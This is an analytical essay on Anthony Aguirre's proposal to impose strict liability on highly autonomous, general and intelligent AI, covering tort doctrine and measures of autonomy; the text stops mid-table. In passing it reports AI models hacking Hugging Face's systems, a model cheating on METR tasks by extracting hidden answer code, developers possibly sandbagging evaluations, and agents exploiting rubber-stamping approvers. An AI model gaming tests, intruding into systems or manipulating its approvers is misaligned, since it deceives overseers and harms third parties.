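# Strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence

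## The proposal and the legal terms it uses

In March 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposed strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company that builds or runs such a system would have to pay for the harm the system causes, even if the company had taken every reasonable care. Makers of other AI systems would stay under the ordinary law, where an injured person has to show that somebody was careless. Autonomy means carrying out tasks with many steps without much human oversight; generality means working across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained the system for; and intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. Aguirre calls systems with all three traits artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the liability rule is one of four measures he proposed to stop companies from building them.

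### Aguirre and his essay

Aguirre is a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-creator of the forecasting site Metaculus. He also leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. His profile page, Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre*, now lists him as president and CEO, but the Future of Life Institute Podcast introduced him as executive director when the essay was new. A disclaimer in Keep the Future Human's *Acknowledgements* says the essay gives his own opinions and not FLI's official position, though the two are "compatible". Readers could easily miss this distinction because FLI holds the copyright in the essay's website.

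Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should close the "gates" to AGI and to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His main reason is that he doubts people could control something faster and smarter than they are that they can neither understand nor predict. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can tell what a finished system will do by inspecting it. Other dangers would remain even if engineers could make such systems follow their owners' wishes. A few companies could take over much of the economy by replacing workers outright, and a state might go to war to stop a rival from building such systems first. Any company that stopped alone would expect its competitors to continue, so he thinks governments would have to stop the companies and then agree among themselves to stop as well.

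### The four measures

Aguirre's plan, set out in *How to not build AGI*, the essay's eighth chapter, begins with measuring "compute", the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and measure a running system's speed in FLOP per second. Aguirre wants a standards body to set the counting rules and developers to report any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. He roughly estimates that the second figure corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, costing about $5 million. Companies would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof to each output.

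Without the counting rules, a developer could hide compute. In *Compute accounting technical details*, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the final output, including fine-tuning and data preparation. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one.

The proposal then sets hard caps of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system, each a hundred times higher than the reporting threshold. A cluster running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in about four months. Aguirre picked 10^27 because it was larger than any training run as of March 2025, and he would adjust it later.

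Enforcement would rely on AI chips, which manufacturers can equip with security features like those in phones, so that a chip stops working unless an outside "governor" keeps renewing its permission. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could check compliance through a handful of companies. He proposes that the US government first ask companies to halt any training run above the cap, then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries over an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

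Aguirre admits that the caps could quickly become ineffective. He cites research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^26 in two and a half years, and regulators would have to keep lowering the caps.

The caps are meant to rule out superintelligence, and they also do little about AGI. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and Aguirre thinks a cap would have to be quite low to block an AGI strong enough to disrupt society. His third measure, enhanced liability, is therefore meant to discourage companies from building AGI that falls under the caps.

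The fourth measure is safety regulation, probably by a new agency. To get the licence they would need, developers would have to submit a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) and pass independent audits. The requirements would rise in tiers, from simple notification for weak systems to numerical safety guarantees for the strongest, due before development begins.

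### Tool AI

Aguirre wants the AI industry to continue, but to build what he calls "tool AI", which people use and control and which does not replace them. One example is a bot that bids in auctions, which acts on its own but has only that task and is not especially clever. Another is AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but can do nothing else. More ambitious examples include an "oracle" that knows a great deal about everything but only answers questions, and composite systems in which several limited components work together in a way that people can follow.

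Tools can still hurt people, but Aguirre says a chainsaw, unlike a pet tiger, is not unsafe by nature. He calls a system controllable only if people remain centrally involved in its important decisions and, where it acts alone, its makers quantify the probability of failure and justify their estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

He acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive without AGI, and he considers this a real drawback. He mentions only in a footnote a technical problem that seems serious for the whole scheme. Pushing hard on one of the three traits tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company could set out to build a tool and end up with a system that a small modification would turn into AGI.

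He still proposes Tool AI as the alternative. In September 2026 he told Scripps News that companies should build tools that ordinary people want and leave "the scary rogue things" alone (*Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*). The show notes for the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* list liability among the safeguards he now recommends alongside such tools.

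### The legal terms, with a blasting company and a house

Suppose a company uses dynamite to cut a tunnel, and the foundation of a neighbour's house cracks after one blast. The neighbour can sue in tort, the branch of law that lets people claim money for wrongs done to them other than breach of contract.

In most tort cases the claimant has to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. If this rule applied to a company whose blasting cracked a neighbour's foundation, the neighbour would have to show, for instance, that the company used too much explosive and that this caused the crack. If the company had taken reasonable care, the neighbour would pay for the repairs.

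Under strict liability, the neighbour does not have to prove carelessness. American courts reserve this treatment for a few kinds of conduct, which they call abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous activities. Under the instruction that California judges read to juries, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2024), people who engage in such activities are responsible for the resulting harm "regardless of how carefully" they work. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) explains the reason with the same example, blasting, which carries an unavoidable risk that debris will land somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful. Courts treat keeping wild animals similarly.

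Courts decided almost exactly this case after the Perini Corporation, blasting a tunnel for the City of New York in November 1962, damaged a Brooklyn garage and a car inside it. According to Quimbee's *Spano v. Perini Corp*, nobody introduced evidence at trial that Perini had been negligent. The trial court still awarded the garage owner $4,400 and the car owner $329, but two appeal courts sided with Perini. Chief Judge Fuld (1969) explained in *Ann Spano v. Perini Corporation* that New York law had required proof of negligence since 1893 unless the blast physically invaded the neighbour's property. New York's highest court dropped that requirement. The later opinion in *Carmel Associates Inc v Turner*, on the case-law site Midpage, states that a blaster is now liable without fault for injury to neighbouring property.

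Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but must still prove harm and that the defendant's activity caused it. CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, from a torts textbook, lists the elements as action, causation and harm. Aguirre's explanation is too loose. In a footnote to the chapter on his plan, he writes that developers are responsible for harm "by default", which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the company pays unless it can clear itself.

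Strict liability still leaves room to dispute causation, as in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, which Open Casebook reprints. The Dyers blamed a drilling company's blasting for damage to their property. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, as the Dyers had asked, but it did not order the company to pay. It sent the case back because the two sides still disagreed about whether the blasting had caused the damage.

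With AI, causation could be the harder part to prove. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to Reuters reporting that Porcaro cites. If the company responsible did not admit it, a victim would have to trace the intrusion to a particular company's model before strict liability could help.

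Suppose two firms worked on the tunnel, one drilling the holes and the other setting the charges, and the repairs cost $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full $100,000 from either firm. The firm that pays must then recover a share from the other, and if the other has gone bankrupt, the firm that paid bears the whole loss. Aguirre wants this rule for AI because so many parties can contribute to one system.

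Product liability is a separate route. If the blasters worked properly but a detonator went off early because the factory had wired it wrongly, the neighbour could sue the manufacturer, and would have to show a defect. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2017) lists three kinds: a mistake in manufacturing, a bad design, or missing instructions and warnings. Lawyers often call this strict liability too, but the term is misleading for design defects. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, switched to a test for design defects that weighs risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

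Aguirre's footnote also confuses the two routes by describing strict liability as a standard for abnormally dangerous "products". His appendix correctly applies the label to an activity, the creation and operation of the system. The distinction matters because a claimant who relies on a dangerous activity does not have to find a defect in a neural network that its own developers cannot fully explain.

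Ordinary damages compensate the neighbour for the cracked foundation. If the managers knew that the charges were too large and fired them anyway to save a day's work, the court might add punitive damages, an extra sum to punish the company and deter others. An injunction is a judge's order to do something or to stop doing it, and the neighbour could seek one to halt the blasting before the house cracks. Aguirre's provisions include injunctions but not punitive damages.

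### The liability proposal

Aguirre wants legislators to declare that creating and operating an AI system that is highly autonomous, general and capable is an abnormally dangerous activity. The companies that create, provide or host such a system, but not its end users, would then bear strict, joint and several liability for any harm it causes. If a system lacks one of these traits, or its developer shows that it is small or safe enough, ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. The legislation would also specify when a judge may order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

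### Why Aguirre would start with liability

Liability is third on Aguirre's list, but he wants it early, while governments are still preparing the regulation that he thinks must eventually be the main safeguard. His first reason is that legislators could clarify liability at once and leave the detailed technical standards for later. Serious regulation takes longer because it needs political conviction and has to get past industry opposition. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

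He also says that AI developers are already liable for the damage they cause, so a statute would only clarify their position. This is half right. No general exemption protects developers, and people have begun to sue. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* mentions a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, and one against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself. California has gone a little further with AB 316. According to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, the law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. None of this is strict liability for dangerous AI, and in July 2026 Porcaro still expected somebody to try arguing for that in court. Aguirre's statute would therefore change the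 law a good deal for the systems he has in mind.

His reasons for wanting strict liability in particular are better. Fault is hard to trace when many parties contribute to a system whose workings nobody understands. A company that must pay for accidents regardless of fault has a reason to avoid the activity until it can make it safe, whereas negligence only gives it a reason to be as careful as a court would require. A developer who wants to return to the ordinary rules has to keep records and run tests to produce evidence of safety.

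The claim about speed needs more scrutiny, because a liability statute also has to pass a legislature and would presumably meet the same opponents. Aguirre recalls that most AI companies opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considers "quite low-touch", and strict liability with criminal penalties for executives is much more severe. He also concedes that lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines too small to matter to these companies, which is why he wants executives to be personally at risk. Because judgments will come late, liability can work quickly only through fear of them.

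Commentators also disagree about whether courts are the right place to start. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too soon to rely on tort law because the norms of AI are still forming and judges lack technical expertise. He also worries that a patchwork of state rules would hurt smaller developers. In a blog post, the Institute for Law & AI replies that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Frazier's point about expertise seems to count most against negligence, where a judge or jury has to decide what reasonable care means in cutting-edge AI research. Porcaro points out that strict liability removes that question. Aguirre's version raises another technical question, though, because a court would have to decide whether the system was autonomous, general and intelligent enough for the rule to apply.

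## Autonomy: what it means and how it could be measured

Aguirre gives a test for autonomy in Appendix D of Keep the Future Human. A system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform" tasks with many steps, or if it can take complex actions "that are real-world relevant". It must do either "without significant human oversight or intervention". His examples are autonomous vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. His counter-examples are image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

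The words "can easily be made to perform" are the hardest to apply. They make autonomy depend on what someone could modify the system to do, and Aguirre does not specify who. A developer who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain it, while a customer who only sends it messages usually cannot. What counts as easy also changes over time. A modification that takes a research team months when a model is released may take a student an afternoon two years later, once someone has published the software. Legislators would need to decide whether courts should judge ease at the time of the model's release or at the time of the accident.

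Aguirre would also let a developer return to fault-based liability by showing that its system is "passive". Appendix C defines this as having very little ability to take actions or do complex tasks without direct human involvement and control, "even under modest modification". "Easily" and "modest" do not mean quite the same thing, and each side in a lawsuit would presumably rely on the word that helped its case. Deleting a line of code that requires a person's approval is both easy and modest. Retraining a model on a few thousand examples of agents at work is a modest change for its developer but probably not an easy one for most customers.

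### Automation, goals and supervision

Ordinary software can also run for years with nobody watching. A payroll program pays thousands of people every month by following fixed instructions, and few people would call it autonomous. Aguirre separates such software from AI, which learns from data how to do a task, but he leaves this distinction out of his test for autonomy. He counts trading bots as strongly autonomous, although many of them also follow fixed rules. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) separates the two more clearly. It defines an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in an environment that is not fully predictable, and a payroll program makes no plans. The omission in Aguirre's test would rarely matter in court, because fixed-rule software is not general enough to fall under strict liability.

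Autonomy is also different from having goals of one's own. Aguirre treats independence of action as one scale and a system's loyalty as another, which runs from "obedient" to its user to "sovereign", meaning driven mainly by its own goals. A self-driving car acts independently, but the passenger picks the destination. Aguirre thinks autonomy and sovereignty tend to rise together, but his legal test covers only autonomy. This helps claimants a great deal, because nobody can reliably identify a system's goals by inspecting its neural network.

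Autonomy in Aguirre's sense requires both freedom from supervision and the power to act. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate the two in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They imagine an agent that can use only a calculator and does sums all day in the background. They say it has high autonomy, because no user is involved, but low "agency", because it can do so little. Aguirre would not call it autonomous at all, since its actions are neither complex nor consequential.

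### Whether autonomy belongs to the model, its tools or its permissions

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They describe five versions of an agent, all with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The versions range from one that suggests search terms while the user does the research to one that writes the whole report while the user watches. If developers can set autonomy this way, a court should look at the permissions the customer granted.

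Under Aguirre's wording, by contrast, a model that would work well under loose permissions is already strongly autonomous under tight ones, because a customer can loosen permissions in a minute. This is probably the better rule for developers, because they have to know their legal position before they learn what their customers will permit. But a company would gain nothing under this test by building in a serious approval step, unless customers would find the step hard to remove.

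Aguirre's own examples show why this choice matters. A self-driving car clearly qualifies, because it makes a long series of decisions that can kill people, and a robotaxi has no driver to correct it. A trading bot is less clear, because each trade may be a simple action that the bot repeats thousands of times. The bot qualifies only if a court treats the whole pattern of trading as a complex action.

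GPT-4 is a harder case for Aguirre. By itself it only produces text, but programmers soon wrapped it in software such as AutoGPT, which carried out the steps the model proposed and sent it the results. Aguirre writes elsewhere in the essay that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". He also gives a 90% chance that AI will reach human-level agency by combining current methods with other known techniques. By his own account, then, someone could easily have turned GPT-4 into an agent.

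The best defence of his classification is that GPT-4 was bad at acting autonomously. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that GPT-4 succeeded only half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Aguirre explains in a footnote that long tasks are demanding because a worker needs about 97% reliability on each step to get a 20-step task right half the time. If errors are independent and can't be corrected, a worker with 99% reliability could get a task of about 69 steps right half the time. A small gain in competence can therefore produce a large gain in autonomy, even if nobody is working on autonomy. GPT-4 was exempt because it lacked skill, so a more capable model in the same wrapper would not be exempt.

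Suppose a company sells access to a much better model that only answers questions. A customer writes a short program that reads the answers and acts on them, sending emails and moving money. The company supplied no tools, but it sold something that a customer could easily make autonomous, so the model would not count as passive either. This is a problem for the "oracle", one of Aguirre's favoured kinds of tool AI. Forbidding such uses in the contract would not make the program any harder to write. The company would have a better argument that its model is passive if it blocked accounts that send automated requests.

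The last hard case is an agent whose human approver says yes to everything. The dispute would be over the word "significant" in Aguirre's test. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and worry that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored user to get risky actions approved. The operator's logs would be good evidence, because a court could use them to check how often the approver refused, how long each decision took and whether the screen showed enough information to judge the request.

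Approvers may also have too much to read. A Russian news report on OpenAI's internal data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the agents' output at 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher who did nothing but check for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. However, a careless approver makes little difference to the developer's liability, because the agent could easily run without any approver if a customer replaced the clicks with a script.

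### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to quantify an aspect of autonomy is METR's "50% time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable timings. It then connects the AI model to software that provides tools, runs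 it six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

The model usually does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as predicting success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the chance p of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

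where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half. If a model had a horizon of 12 hours and β were 1, the curve would give it an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour task.

According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of all 12-hour jobs, because real work is messier than METR's tasks and an experienced employee knows things about a project that METR's contractors do not.

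The table gives METR's estimates for a few models. The figures for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are from METR's main series, and the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is from a separate METR evaluation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from a report by The Information.

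| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
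| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as success | over 270 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | |

Cotra, who works at METR, says the intervals are so wide because METR has few very long tasks, it often has to guess how long they would take people, and the best models now solve nearly all the tasks in the set. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could raise a score considerably. METR warned in May 2026 that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

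METR has since added much longer tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The same update includes tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

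### What a court could do with the numbers

Suppose that a statute defined strong autonomy as a time horizon above eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR cannot be confident that the model exceeds the threshold. But a claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that something is more likely than not, and the 12-hour estimate is decent evidence of a horizon above eight. Wide intervals would lead to expensive arguments between experts, which courts are used to handling.

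The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a bigger problem, because if the statutory line were 40 hours, the model would fall well below it under one scoring method and well above it under the other two. More data would not settle which figure to use, since the methods differ in what they count. METR found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally scores such runs as failures, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work as set, but less sense for liability. A model that finds its own way around a task's restrictions shows the kind of independence that worries Aguirre, so a court might reasonably count the cheating as evidence of autonomy. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

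A stricter success rate would not solve this. A legislature might prefer an 80% horizon because a 50% success rate is too low for some purposes, such as driving. But METR (2026) points out that its curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit the 80% point separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the new successes can flatten the whole curve and lower the model's 80% horizon, so a developer could improve its model and move it further below the legal threshold.

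Developers could also get a low score by testing a model with poor software around it or cutting its runs short. Companies like high scores today, but under Aguirre's scheme a low one could save them a lot of money. Courts would therefore need independent evaluators with good access. METR does not fully meet these requirements. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the Sol report before publication, and although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, it tells readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. METR also skips some models, so a claimant might find no figure for the system that caused the harm.

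Some also dispute whether the horizon describes real work at all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models. These results suggest a horizon far shorter than a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now.

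His criticism is a fair objection to using the horizon to predict how soon AI will replace researchers, but a weaker one to using it in a liability case. Breaking into a computer is much more like METR's tasks than like open-ended research, because the attacker can tell whether it worked. An agent that fails half the time can also keep trying. The chart is least useful for harms outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving, but with less robust data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

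A horizon would therefore be useful expert evidence about software agents, but a poor statutory definition of autonomy. It does not measure how much supervision an agent has, which is half of Aguirre's test.

### Grading autonomy by the human's role

Feng and colleagues measure supervision directly, by what the user still has to do. At level 1 the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the two collaborate, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads the work and consults the user for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user can only observe the agent or shut it off in an emergency.

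Feng and colleagues also propose a test for these levels. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while offering approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The result depends heavily on whether the tester may change the agent first. An agent that stops to wait for approval cannot finish alone, so it will be rated level 4, but it might reach level 5 if the tester deletes the approval step. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" suggests that the tester should delete it. To make this workable, a regulator could publish a list of permitted modifications and test the agent after making them.

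An outside body could then issue what Feng and colleagues call an autonomy certificate, which records the highest level at which an agent will operate. The certificate would lapse if anybody changed the agent's tools or environment in a way that altered its behaviour. The seller of a chat-only model would then at least have a clear record of what it had sold if a customer later connected the model to a bank account.

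The scale has two weaknesses as a legal test. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent could be at level 3 because it consults a second agent, with no person involved. Aguirre requires human oversight, and a statute would have to do the same. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that levels 4 and 5 can be equally risky if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval. If legislators drew the line between those levels, companies could avoid strict liability by adding an approval button.

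### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face think that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Their scale ranks AI systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

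They considered how the benefits and risks for each of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change as people hand over control. Some benefits grow, because a more autonomous agent can take on more work. But errors also compound over many steps, and an agent with wide access can delete files or spend money much as its user could. Their strongest argument is that an agent at the top level, which writes its own code, can create security breaches that developers did not foresee. At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

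They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The incident supports keeping a person in charge of decisions to launch missiles, but it is much weaker support for a general ban on agents that write and run their own code.

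Mitchell and colleagues discuss the opposing view that full autonomy could help scientists understand human intelligence or make up for human error, and that AGI could help with climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control even over AGI, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That finding is too strong, because Feng and colleagues describe cases where a user who cannot follow very complex information would only add mistakes, and where a sealed test environment might make full autonomy acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues also analyze values and examples but do not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their more modest claim that risk tends to rise as people give up control is easier to accept, and Aguirre needs only that claim for his first trait.

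However, their top level would be a poor trigger for strict liability. Their text reserves full autonomy for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table omits that condition, and without it an everyday coding assistant that runs its own code would qualify. A driverless taxi would not qualify unless it wrote its own software, even though Aguirre calls such vehicles strongly autonomous and a passenger with only a stop button is an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale. If a legislature used "autonomous" without defining it, judges would have to choose between these meanings after an accident.

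## Generality and intelligence: what they mean and how they could be measured

Appendix D of Keep the Future Human also has short tests for generality and intelligence. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and has "significant ability to learn new tasks". It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

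Aguirre illustrates both tests with examples and counter-examples, including AlphaFold, MuZero and o3. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. MuZero is a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, and o3 is an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

| System | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | no |
| MuZero | yes | yes |
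| AlphaFold | no | yes |
| o3 | not listed | yes |
| Autonomous vehicles | no | not listed |
| Image generators | no | not listed |
| Siri | not listed | no |

Most of these are what a reader would expect, but MuZero is a surprise.

### Why a game-playing system counts as general

MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules, but it only plays games. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, as narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a model that can only play chess or video games as an example of a model that is not general-purpose.

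Aguirre was probably thinking of the learning method. DeepMind used one method for all the games but trained a separate network for each, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go. Aguirre writes elsewhere that narrow AI "requires retraining for new tasks", and he lists chess programs as narrow. By that definition, the method is general but produces only narrow networks.

A court should judge the generality of the trained network, because that is what somebody runs and what can hurt people. If it judged the method used to build the network instead, very few systems would count as narrow, because engineers use much the same design for a chatbot as for a program that only transcribes speech.

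Aguirre's essay suggests a better test, which is whether a system's scope is predictable. He says narrow AI has a predictable scope, like ordinary software. A top chess program may make moves nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. GPT-4's trainers set out to make it generate text accurately, and it turned out to have many abilities they had not planned. This distinction fits the case for strict liability well, since a developer who cannot list what its system might do cannot take precautions against all of it. It would also classify each MuZero network as narrow.

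Some systems will be neither general nor narrow. The safe harbour for "narrow" AI in Appendix C covers a system with "a fixed and quite limited scope", designed and trained specifically for its tasks. A hospital system that reads scans, drafts letters and orders tests might be too broad for the safe harbour yet far less general than GPT-4. Its supplier stays under negligence if a claimant has to prove that the system is general, but may face strict liability if the supplier has to prove that it is narrow. Aguirre acknowledges that many designs lie between the extremes, but he does not say who should bear the burden of proof.

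### Breadth and the ability to learn

The generality test also combines the ability to do many kinds of tasks with the ability to learn new ones. A chatbot can know something about most subjects without retaining anything from its conversations, while a child learns quickly despite knowing little. Morris and colleagues review definitions of AGI that emphasize one ability or the other. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, mainly because they could do so many kinds of tasks. Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system to be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can.

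Aguirre requires both, so GPT-4, his leading example of a general system, may not qualify. It can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a conversation but does not retain it after the conversation ends. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5 zero for storing new information in long-term memory. A developer's lawyer could use that score to argue that neither model has a "significant" ability to learn.

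The claimant could reply that learning within a conversation is enough, or that the developer can always retrain the model. The second reply is too broad, because people can also retrain image generators, which Aguirre says are not general. A statute would have to specify which kind of learning counts. Breadth is easier to prove, since an expert witness can give the model a set of unrelated tasks and report the results. Lasting memory would also matter because a system that keeps learning after its release may acquire abilities that its developer never tested.

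### One expert skill or many

AlphaFold passes the intelligence test with a single skill, while a general model needs expert skills in many fields to pass. The higher bar for general models makes some sense, because a chatbot judged only on its best task might pass by correcting spelling. But it leaves a gap in liability, since a general model with expert skill in only one field would fail the test and so escape strict liability.

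Suppose a general model hacks computers as well as the best professionals but drafts contracts and diagnoses illnesses like a beginner. It lacks strong intelligence because it is not expert across a broad range of tasks, so if it attacked a hospital, its developer would be liable only for negligence. The same would be true for a program that could only hack, which would have strong intelligence but not generality. Legislators could extend strict liability to the general model by asking whether it matched experts in the skill it used to cause the harm.

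Unless the law sets a number, juries would have to decide how many fields make a broad range. In the appendix, Aguirre lists o3 as strongly intelligent without reservation, but in the main text he says only that o3, with tools and supporting software, may have reached expert level "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". These fields are closely related, and a jury might not consider them a broad range. The ARCH Act, a model state bill that FLI published in July 2026, has a two-domain test.

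### How a statement of purpose could lower liability

Appendix C also has a safe harbour for "weak" AI, which it describes as roughly below expert level at "the tasks for which it is intended". The intelligence test in Appendix D is based on the tasks a system does best. The two sets of tasks can be very different, and the developer states what its product is for.

Suppose a company's model programs as well as an expert but writes mediocre fiction, and the company describes it as a companion for writing short stories. The model would then be strongly intelligent under Appendix D but weakly intelligent under Appendix C. If it later damaged a computer network, the company could argue that the victim must prove the company was careless. A competitor that honestly sold the same model for professional programming would be strictly liable for the same damage.

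The statement could even be ambitious. A company could say its model is intended to run a multinational business unaided. If no model can yet do that as well as an experienced chief executive, the company's model counts as weak.

As a safeguard, Aguirre would require an agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, to approve the developer's safety case. An alert auditor would look at the prices, the advertising and how customers use the model. But the auditor would need a legal reason to reject the developer's description, and Appendix C does not provide one. The simplest fix is to use, in both places, the tasks a system does best. European legislators seem to have anticipated the problem, because the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

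### The Levels of AGI grid

Researchers have tried to replace phrases such as "broad range" and "expert level" with measurements. In 2023 Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. Above "No AI", they defined five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
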